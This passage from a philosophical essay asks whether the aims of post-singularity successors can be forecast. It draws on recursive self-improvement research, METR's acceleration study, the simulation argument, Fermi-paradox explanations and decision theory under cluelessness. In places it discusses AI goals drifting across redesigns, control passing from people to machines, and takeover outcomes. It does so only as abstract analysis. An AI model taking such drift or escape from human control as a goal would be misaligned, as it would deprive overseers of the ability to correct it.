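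Neither equation implies anything about motives. The same value of x could describe the computers of a civilisation that worships its ancestors or of one that has deleted every trace of them. Divergence also doesn't mean that foresight fails, since anyone who knows that dx/dt = x² can calculate the date of the singularity from the start.

### Outsiders and insiders

Hutter also asks who would notice an explosion. He calls software minds taking part in it insiders, and ordinary humans watching it outsiders. In an argument he takes from Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once AIs running on those computers do the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it one year, the next six months, and so on, so all the doublings are over within four years.

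For insiders, each doubling still takes two years of their own time, so an endless future fits into those four years. The outside world seems to them to slow down and finally stop. Hutter observes that this is the reverse of a black hole, where an astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, but a distant observer never sees her cross the horizon. If everything inside speeds up equally, insiders who can't see out won't notice any change.

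Outsiders could record events inside and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thinks they could eventually measure only coarse statistics. They might not recognise what they saw as intelligence, because insiders would have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise.

That is a kind of barrier, but it stops outsiders from seeing events, not from knowing what insiders want. If insiders already wanted to honour their dead, running them faster wouldn't change that. Hutter also makes a forecast about motives. He expects competition to leave a society mostly of minds that want more computing power, whatever goals they began with, though he allows that a single mind or a tightly governed society could be different.

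Hutter also suggests that the far end of the process might be easier to study than the middle. If competition pushes minds toward the greatest possible intelligence, their society would come to resemble a group of AIXI agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Because its definition is exact, people can try to prove things about it. Hutter thinks it would probably copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. But no real computer can run AIXI, and the theory doesn't specify what the successors would find rewarding.

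### A billion years or several

After Vinge softened his claim in 1998, Hanson said the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they survived another billion years and kept improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AIs would appear within a few decades and cause a change that large within a few years of arriving. Hanson thought Vinge had admitted that the transition might be slower without giving an analysis to support a fast one.

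If the two sides agree about how much will change but disagree about how long it will take, the single boundary and the gradual fade may be the same decline measured differently. Suppose that a forecast loses half its accuracy each time the successors' capability doubles. Measured in doublings, this is a gradual fade. On Yudkowsky's schedule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the forecast keeps half its accuracy after two years, a quarter after three, an eighth after three and a half, and none by the end of the fourth year. Measured in years, it appears to fail at a boundary. If every doubling took two years, the forecast would still have a quarter of its accuracy after four years.

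Greater capability doesn't always make forecasts of motives less accurate. Chess programs have become far stronger since Deep Blue, but their goal is still to win. Forecasts of an agent's goals are more likely to fail when somebody rewrites the goals or when control passes to a different agent. Small errors in passing goals from one design to the next can add up over a hundred redesigns, whether the redesigns take one year or a thousand. Faster progress makes the errors add up sooner and leaves people less time to notice and correct them.

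### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Whether the change could happen in years rather than centuries is partly an empirical question, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find better algorithms. The outcome depends on how much the pace of discovery rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held constant. If it rises by less than 1 per cent, growth gradually fades. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential. If it rises by more, the acceleration sustains itself, at least until something such as a shortage of data weakens the loop. In the equation dx/dt = x², it rises by 2 per cent.

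To see which case we are in, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents launched, although the figure has been rising.

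A simplified calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, that gain raises research productivity by about 0.6 per cent. If that eventually improves algorithms by another 0.6 per cent, the next round adds 0.36 per cent, and the gains, including the original 1 per cent, sum to about 2.5 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, each gain would lead to another almost as large, and the total would keep growing for many more rounds.

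The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without using AI.

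The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times. It also reports METR's warnings that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow and that tasks with easily checked answers may exaggerate the improvement. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

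Even if the pace has doubled, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. In the simplified calculation, a loop well below the threshold still turns each 1 per cent gain into about 2.5 per cent. Anthropic was also changing its other inputs. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He added that METR thought the pace could accelerate further by default.

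An earlier speed-up had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that on three measures of capability, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. This fits a new method better than a runaway loop, since a new method can speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating.

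The economist Noah Smith sets out both sides of the dispute on his blog Noahpinion. In a guest post there in September 2026, Ramez Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would make each gain in capability add less speed than the last, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report appeared two months later and used results from unreleased models, so it weakens his last point more than the others. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. Smith thinks the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

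People have also found the speed of AI research hard to forecast. In a survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that a measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. A year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic already ranged up to a threefold speed-up, though the two studies measured progress differently.

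### "We are past the event horizon"

Some people say we have already reached or passed the boundary. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

The event horizon metaphor makes these claims hard to test, because a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special on crossing its horizon. Klainerman takes the horizon to mean the point of no return, when a system can improve itself without people, and he doubts that anyone has reached it. He compares AI with attempts to build a living cell from chemicals, where researchers have made many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another.

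A point of no return also differs from a limit on foresight. A canoeist who can no longer paddle away from a waterfall may know exactly where she is going. Altman's essay, "The Gentle Singularity", predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He may be wrong, but he is forecasting human motives well past the event horizon he describes.

Smith doubts that we could tell an explosion from what is already happening. He says that in about three years AI went from being unable to add two numbers to solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He also cites research on electrification, which found that productivity rose very quickly where firms adopted electricity, then soon stopped rising. He calls such episodes "little local Singularities". If AI spreads in this way, people may lose the ability to predict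 what happens in banks years before they lose it for schools or families, so forecasts would neither fail at one boundary nor fade evenly.

### Two groups who place the break differently

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes its forecasts as substantially more uncertain from 2027 on. The forecasts up to the end of 2026 rest largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, AI begins to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, which multiplies those trends by factors that nobody has measured before. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting a third world war in that year, except that there are even fewer useful precedents.

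This uncertainty grows at a particular time for a particular reason. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. That is a small error for a forecast made a year and a half earlier, but it concerns speed. It gives little evidence about whether the scenario is right about what its AIs come to want, which depends on how training shapes their goals.

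The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no such break. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but only as fast as people and institutions could adapt. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people staying in charge and spending more of their working time supervising machines.

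If they are right, no transition will happen in the foreseeable future, because humans will keep making the decisive choices. Forecasters could then rely on what they know about human wants and do about as well as they did during industrialisation. METR's findings don't refute this view, because they concern how fast one company improves its models, not who controls the results. It would be stronger evidence against this view if organisations let AI systems make their most important decisions because waiting for human approval had become too slow.

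## What becomes of arguments that assume posthuman motives?

Some philosophers and scientists have built arguments on assumptions about what posthumans would want without first settling whether anyone can know this. Two famous examples are Bostrom's argument about whether we live in a computer simulation and an argument that tries to explain why we see no sign of civilisations elsewhere.

### A million histories in a tenth of a second

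An ancestor simulation is a later civilisation's simulation of people like its own ancestors, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. Bostrom assumes this is possible because he thinks a mind could run on a computer as well as in a brain. In a 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, he estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10^35 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. On those figures, the computer could run a million such histories in a tenth of a second.

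Some critics object that nobody could compute an entire universe. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. The simulators could leave out most of the Earth's interior, for example, and work out what a microscope shows only when somebody looks through it.

If he is right about the computing, the rest of the argument depends on three quantities. Let f_p be the share of civilisations at our level that reach a posthuman stage, f_i the share of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is:

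f_sim = f_p·f_i·N / (f_p·f_i·N + 1)

The 1 represents each civilisation's single unsimulated history. Since people inside a good simulation can't tell they are in one, Bostrom argues that each of us should treat f_sim as the probability of being simulated. N could be enormous, so at least one of his three alternatives must hold: f_p is close to 0, f_i is close to 0, or f_sim is close to 1.

If a tenth of civilisations become posthuman and each interested one runs a million simulations, the answer depends entirely on f_i.

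| f_i | f_p·f_i·N | Probability that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

f_i depends on what posthumans want and permit, so nobody can work it out from physics. Bostrom counts a civilisation as interested if even a few of its members want to run many ancestor simulations and have the resources, unless its laws reliably stop them.

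### Almost nobody must want to

This definition makes a very low f_i hard to achieve. If a posthuman civilisation has a million rich individuals who decide independently, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to run ancestor simulations, the chance that at least one wants to is 63 per cent. For that chance to fall to the figure in the last row of the table, each person's chance would have to be about one in a hundred trillion.

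Bostrom concludes that the second alternative requires advanced civilisations to converge. They could all come to think that ancestor simulations are wrong because the simulated people suffer. He thinks it is not obvious that ethics leads there, since most of us think it is good that humanity exists, and each civilisation would also have to enforce a ban on them. Posthumans could also lose the desire to run such simulations, perhaps because they would have nothing left to learn from them and could have more fun by stimulating their brains directly.

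A singleton would make convergence within a civilisation much easier, because only one decision-maker would have to decline to run simulations. But different civilisations would still have to converge. On the figures in the table, if one singleton in 100,000 ran its million simulations, we would have an even chance of being in a simulation. Only something that affects nearly all civilisations in the same way, such as a moral truth that they all discover and obey, could make f_i much lower than one in 100,000.

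### Would they bother?

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2026 that a superintelligence has no evident incentive to simulate us. A simulation would have to be more than somewhat useful, because the superintelligence could use the same computer for something else and might have a better way to learn the same thing. Lermen says he would never sort thousands of stones into piles whose sizes are prime numbers, even if he were enormously rich. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, similarly argues that simulating our history might take very few resources, but so would astronomically many other things, and a civilisation with finite resources will do only a few of them.

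This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that something requiring so few resources is bound to happen. However, people don't choose such projects at random. Some hobbyists have spent years building cathedrals out of matchsticks because they love cathedrals, and a civilisation is more likely to be interested in its own past than in a pile of stones.

A reader replied to Lermen that biologists would gladly simulate the origin of life, even though humans are vastly more complex than the first living things and feel no kinship with them. So a great difference in intellect need not end curiosity. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because biologists want the simulation to answer a question, and successors with good records may already know the answer to theirs. Or they may find out how they came about after a few runs and stop, in which case N would be small even if f_i were high.

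Successors could also have reasons that have nothing to do with ancestors. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital currency, recalls that interest in ancestors was the main motive people discussed in 2010. He now lists several others:

- curiosity about aliens
- research into what kinds of superintelligence exist elsewhere
- a search for philosophical ideas
- entertainment
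- altruism
- acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had struck a bargain

A civilisation that was good at engineering but bad at philosophy, for example, might simulate a more promising one and copy its results. Each added motive makes it less likely that f_i is tiny, because for that to happen every motive would have to fail in nearly every civilisation. Several of these motives would also lead a civilisation to simulate strangers, so if we are simulated, the simulators may not be descended from anyone like us. But it is just as easy to list reasons not to run simulations, such as cruelty, waste, or the danger that simulated people will build an AI that outwits the simulators.

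Lermen also argues that Bostrom must assume posthumans would run mostly ancestor simulations, because in many other simulated worlds the inhabitants would find no history or could see their creator, and our world isn't like that. But Bostrom's argument doesn't need this assumption. Suppose that a trillion people live before the transition, that their successors create 10^18 simulated minds, and that only one in 10,000 of those minds believes it is living before the transition. There would still be 10^14 mistaken minds, so 99 per cent of everyone with this belief would be wrong.

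Lermen objects most sharply to people who go on to suggest pleading or trading with the simulators. This works only if the simulators are listening and we can sway them, and he sees no basis for working out what such minds are thinking. But he also makes a claim about what such minds would do when he says that if they were interested in our well-being and willing to be kind, we probably wouldn't be here.

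### What ignorance does to the probability

If nobody can know what posthumans want, we can't say whether they would run ancestor simulations. We still can't ignore the possibility that we are simulated, because not knowing f_i doesn't make it small. If a forecaster gives the first and last rows of the table a 50% chance each, her probability of being simulated is the average of 0.99 and 0.001, or about a half.

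She could also spread her uncertainty over a range of values. The results below again assume that a tenth of civilisations become posthuman and that interested ones each run a million simulations.

| How she spreads her uncertainty about f_i | Probability that we are simulated |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all values from 0 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Evenly over powers of ten from 10^-12 to 1 | 0.42 |
| Evenly over powers of ten from 10^-20 to 1 | 0.25 |

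She knows nothing more about posthumans in one row than in another. The probabilities differ only because she has described the same ignorance in different ways. (Some philosophers would also give extra weight to possible worlds that contain more observers, which would change the figures again.)

Bostrom originally suggested assigning roughly equal probability to the three alternatives, which is another way to describe ignorance. He is more cautious in the FAQ, where he says that we have no very strong evidence for or against any of them, gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", and usually declines to name a number. He also thinks that many people who find one alternative obvious are overconfident.

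Someone who fully accepts the Unpredictability thesis can't assign any probability to f_i. They can still accept that at least one of the three alternatives is true, because that holds for any value of f_i. But they can't say which is most likely, so they have no more reason to dismiss the simulation hypothesis than to believe it.

Evidence about motives could change this a great deal. Bostrom points out that if we ever run ancestor simulations ourselves, we will have strong evidence against the first two alternatives and will have to conclude that we are probably simulated.

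### Too strange to talk to

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy is old enough for another civilisation to have crossed it many times over, yet we see no trace of one. In his 1995 Wired interview, Vinge said that the singularity might explain this. He knew of two theories, that civilisations exterminate themselves and that they become too weird to interact with. He had come to think the second more likely because he could see humans "becoming weird".

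Bostrom rejected this explanation in 1998, when he forecast that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding wave. We would probably notice that the colonists had rebuilt the stars around us, even if we had no idea how to talk to them.

Vinge's explanation also has to hold for every civilisation close enough for us to notice. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) observe that a single unusual civilisation, or a group within one, would refute such an explanation. If there were 1,000 civilisations and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of staying unnoticed, the chance that they all did would be about 0.004 per cent.

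Unpredictable motives make it harder to explain why we see no alien civilisations. If their successors might want almost anything, some of them should want something that we would notice. Vinge could answer that we have already seen these civilisations and mistaken them for nature, as he thought people might do with the Zones in his novels. That may be true, but almost anything we saw in the sky would fit this explanation equally well.

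Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that one very old civilisation might impose the silence on others by controlling our whole region of space and stopping younger civilisations from sending out self-replicating probes. We would then need to explain only one civilisation's motives.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

The same paper proposes a reason such a civilisation might itself be quiet. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season. The aestivation hypothesis is that advanced civilisations have already spread through space and are now waiting for the universe to cool.

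The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can carry out many steps without erasing anything, but it has to erase some bits to correct errors.

| Temperature | Minimum energy to erase one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules | 3.5 × 10^20 |
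| 3 K (roughly the background radiation today) | 2.9 × 10^-23 joules | 3.5 × 10^22 |

The background radiation will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches roughly 3 × 10^-30 K. A joule saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that using the Earth's mass as fuel then would power more computation than using the observable universe as fuel today.

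The hypothesis assumes that the civilisation wants computation or something that requires it. Sandberg and colleagues think nearly any goal requires computation. The civilisation must also be patient, though it would not experience the wait if it could switch itself off. Its members must agree to the plan, because anyone who woke early could use up the resources the others were saving.

They also use the sky as evidence about motives. Colliding galaxies can fling matter into the space between them, where it is hard to recover. A civilisation that wanted to save as much mass and energy as possible would have reason to steer galaxies apart, and we would easily see this happening. Since we don't, any sleepers nearby probably don't care much about such losses. This is rare evidence about what a civilisation wants after its own boom, but it applies only if the sleepers exist.

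In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept for the sake of argument that a civilisation wants as much computation as possible, but deny that it would gain by waiting. The formula kT ln 2 gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the resulting entropy (disorder) goes into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this entropy must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, and a civilisation can put the entropy there instead.

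Two blocks of metal illustrate this. One is at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block, until both reach 250 K. In the ideal case, this erases about 5 × 10^22 bits. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for the sky to cool.

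On this account, a civilisation has no reason to aestivate until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling sky even gives it an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. They say the same holds for a civilisation that wants to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art. If they are right, a desire for computation is a reason to expect visible activity, not silence. The two groups assumed the same motive but made opposite forecasts because they disagreed about the physics.

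### Looking for heat

Astronomers can avoid most guesses about motives by looking for waste heat, which nearly any large project would produce. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect its light, an arrangement now usually called a Dyson sphere. Whatever the civilisation did with this energy, most of it would eventually escape as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect.

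In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), Wright, Griffith and colleagues worked out how to turn a galaxy's infrared brightness into an upper limit on the energy its inhabitants use. They concluded that civilisations using about as much energy as all the stars in their galaxy give off are very rare in the nearby universe. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) describes a later search by Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found no such civilisations. Lacki concluded that they effectively do not exist in the observable universe, but his limits apply only to galaxies completely covered by very cold structures.

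*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a rule to interpret a search that finds nothing. If a share f of galaxies contained what astronomers were looking for, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be about e^(−fN). That chance is 5 per cent when fN is 3, so finding none implies with 95 per cent confidence that f is below 3/N. By this rule, Lacki's result means that fewer than one galaxy in a million is completely covered in a way he could have detected.

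Searches of fewer galaxies can look for much smaller projects. Techno-Science's *129 Galaxien untersucht, um eine außerirdische Zivilisation aufzuspüren* describes a study of 129 nearby galaxies. Researchers tested their method by adding artificial signals to the data 1,419 times. In quiet galaxies, the method could detect collector swarms intercepting about 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. But even if none of the 129 galaxies contains such a swarm, up to 2.3 per cent of galaxies could still have one under the 3/N rule.

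Astronomers can check individual stars within our galaxy. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched about five million of them and in 2024 reported seven M dwarfs (small, dim, red stars) that gave off more infrared light than expected. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that distant galaxies full of hot dust are common enough to explain all seven, if one lies almost exactly behind each star.

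Astronomers have used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two of the most promising Dyson sphere candidates. *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Dorminey, 2026) reports that each star's extra infrared light came from a background galaxy within about an arcsecond of it. *JWST Just Examined Two Stars Suspected of Harboring Dyson Spheres* (Starr, 2026) compares that distance to the apparent width of a coin roughly three miles away. The telescope originally used to identify the candidates had blurred each star and its neighboring galaxy into a single point.

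These searches still assume a little about what civilisations do with their energy. A structure at 300 K shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, but one at 30 K peaks at about 100 micrometres, well beyond the Hephaistos search's longest band, at 22 micrometres. A civilisation devoted to computing might prefer to operate at low temperatures. Koberlein (2026), in *If Alien Civilizations Use Hyper-Efficient Computers, They Will Have A Distinct Energy*, suggests that such a civilisation would have a different heat signature, called a Slysh halo, which might be a better target for astronomers. All of these searches would miss a civilisation that wanted very little energy.

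A search that finds nothing limits how many civilisations can be using energy on a large scale, but it can't show whether civilisations are rare or few of them use that much energy. If there are no other civilisations, finding nothing is no evidence about what successors want. If a thousand civilisations have gone through transitions in galaxies that astronomers have searched, nearly all of them must have left most of their galaxy's starlight alone, which would be strong evidence against the forecast that successors will gather all the energy they can.

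## What can be decided now if later aims cannot be predicted?

People living before the transition have to act whether or not they can predict what their successors will want. Bostrom warned in 1998 that the Unpredictability thesis would leave them no reason to try to make the transition go well. That doesn't refute the thesis, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true. But how little must people know about their successors' aims for his conclusion to follow?

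Suppose one forecaster is certain that the successors will spread through the galaxy whatever anyone does now. She knows something important about them, but it doesn't help her choose between two proposed laws. Another forecaster knows almost nothing about the successors, except that they have a 41 per cent chance of leaving humans unharmed under one law and 40 per cent under the other. That gives him a reason to support the first law.

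A forecast helps with a decision only if the predicted outcome depends on which act we choose. Bostrom's conclusion follows even if our ignorance is only partial, as long as it is symmetrical, meaning that we have as much to hope and fear from one act as from another. Even then, the conclusion covers only effects that come after the transition, so a law that prevents an accident next year is worth passing for that reason alone.

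### Cluelessness

Philosophers have found the same problem in everyday acts. In 2000 James Lenman used it against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he argued that many acts affect which people will later exist, and that the effects of these acts are therefore so vast and obscure that the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean".

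*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes how a small act can change who is born. If someone helps an old lady across the road, both of them will be in slightly different places for the rest of the day and will delay or speed up other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds changes which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

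Greaves points out that the good and bad effects of an act almost certainly won't cancel out. If an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. The total is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million, while helping the old lady might itself be worth one unit.

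However, we don't know whether the total will be good or bad. Helping could lead to the birth of a tyrant and walking on to the birth of a great doctor, but the reverse is equally likely. Greaves concludes that these effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, which therefore depends only on the foreseeable benefit. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a blog post that borrows Lenman's title, also defends ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that distant consequences could matter even if we couldn't track them.

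Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself, because we can describe the same ignorance in different ways. If someone takes a book from a shelf we can't see, the probability that it is red seems to be a half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if we divide them into ten colours. The same problem arises with posthumans' interest in ancestor simulations. Greaves thinks the principle is much safer when two stories mirror each other exactly, as those of the tyrant and the doctor do. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning of any kind would fail without it.

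### Reasons on both sides

Acts intended to shape the transition rarely have this symmetry. Research on how to make machines keep their makers' values might lead to successors who care about us, but it might also encourage companies to build a superintelligence sooner, or make the first builder's values permanent. Each possibility rests on a specific reason, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and accepts that the principle of indifference doesn't apply to it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that she can separate simple cases from complex ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

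There may also be important outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) calls our inability to conceive of many relevant futures "unawareness". We can describe other futures only coarsely. "The machines take over", for example, could mean anything from a lifeless galaxy to one full of happy minds.

A single new consideration can reverse a judgement. When Yudkowsky gave up his 1998 view of superintelligence and morality, he had to conclude that hurrying superintelligence along, which he had supported, was among the most dangerous things anyone could do. Even a careful weighing of every consideration he knew of in 1998 would have left out the most important one.

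DiGiovanni proposes giving each act a range of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing details. Suppose that the value of funding a research programme ranges from 3 units worse than doing nothing to 5 units better. We then can't say that funding it is better or worse, but the two options aren't tied either. If they were tied, one extra unit of benefit would make funding the better option. Here it only moves the range to between 2 units worse and 6 units better.

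In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes that we can't justify preferring any act to any other by its total consequences for everyone who will ever exist. He denies that the consequences we haven't thought of cancel out, because discovering one should change what we expect of the rest. He argues that we can't assume this change would be zero on average just because we don't know its direction. We have reasons to expect a change in each direction, and he considers it arbitrary to treat those reasons as exactly balanced.

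*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. People choose careers and spouses without being able to list the possible outcomes, and they don't seem clueless. DiGiovanni would draw the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the details, and he thinks that doing good on a cosmic scale is well past that line.

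If he is right, we could know a lot about the successors and still not know which present act would be best for the universe. But his argument applies only to very far-reaching aims, and he says that honesty and compassion can still guide us. Many people who want the transition to go well have a narrower aim, such as their children surviving it. That is still hard to forecast, but it doesn't require them to weigh the interests of every being in the galaxy.

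### Preparing without predicting

In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz were more optimistic about preparing for a future that people cannot predict. They called predictability "irrelevant" and argued that preparation takes a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt in time.

Bostrom argued in "The Future of Humanity" that learning from experience, watching the present and relying on resilient institutions all require prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present is useful only if we can infer something from it about what comes next. Somebody also has to predict which institutions will prove resilient.

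Crow and Sarewitz are right that the predictions can be very general. A hospital that buys a generator has to predict that its patients will still need electricity and that the generator will work when the mains supply fails, but it doesn't need to know whether a storm or a strike will cause the failure.

General predictions of this kind are harder to make about the transition. If it happens only once, nobody can apply its lessons to a later one. The transition may also remove the reasons an institution has been resilient. A constitution might have survived for two centuries partly because soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced those soldiers, its survival would depend on what the machines want or whom they obey.

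Bostrom agrees that flexible plans often make sense, but he thinks they are not enough, because there may be traps we can avoid only by foreseeing them. Vinge's advice about futures without a singularity may be sensible, but it does not prepare people for the future he thought most likely.

### What waiting is worth

One policy is to put off anything irreversible. In the 1970s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which economists now call option value. For example, if people leave a valley alone, they can still dam it later, but they can't get the valley back after they flood it.

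Suppose a government must make a permanent decision about whether to let the first superintelligence recreate the dead in simulations. The government thinks allowing this has a 60 per cent chance of being a great good, worth 100 units, and a 40 per cent chance of being a great wrong, worth −100. Forbidding it is worth 0. The government could instead wait ten years while philosophers and scientists study the question, but waiting would lose 10 units of value.

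| What the government does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Permits it now | 20 |
| Forbids it now | 0 |
| Waits and learns the truth | 50 |
| Waits and gets an answer that is 80% reliable | 30 |
| Waits and gets an answer that is 60% reliable | 10 |
| Waits to learn the truth, but has a 50% chance that a rival forbids it first | 20 |
| Waits, but the people who learn the truth have the opposite aims | −50 |

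If the government waits and learns the truth, it permits the simulations only when they are good. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 100, minus the 10 units lost by waiting, which leaves 50. An answer that is only 60 per cent reliable has no value, because even an answer of "wrong" would only make the two possibilities equally likely, and the government would still have no reason to forbid the simulations rather than permit them.

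In the last row, people with the opposite aims permit the simulations only when the simulations are wrong. If the chance that such people will be in charge is r, waiting is worth 50 − 100r, which is more than the 20 units from permitting the simulations now only if r is below 30 per cent. A policy of keeping options open therefore relies on a forecast that whoever chooses later will probably use the new knowledge for something we would want.

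In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a delay of this kind through a temporary international agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a probe would take around 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range, so waiting a decade might make little difference. But they think that whoever settles a star system first could probably defend it. A country that broke the agreement might therefore keep the systems it settled, so the plan depends on few countries wanting to break it, or on the others being able to stop them.

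### Choosing a procedure

People could also specify how the successors should decide and leave the outcome open. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B does what Fred really wants by giving him box B.

Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to treat humanity in a similar way. It would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where it could tell what those wishes would be and they mostly agreed. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to do something that people today couldn't understand.

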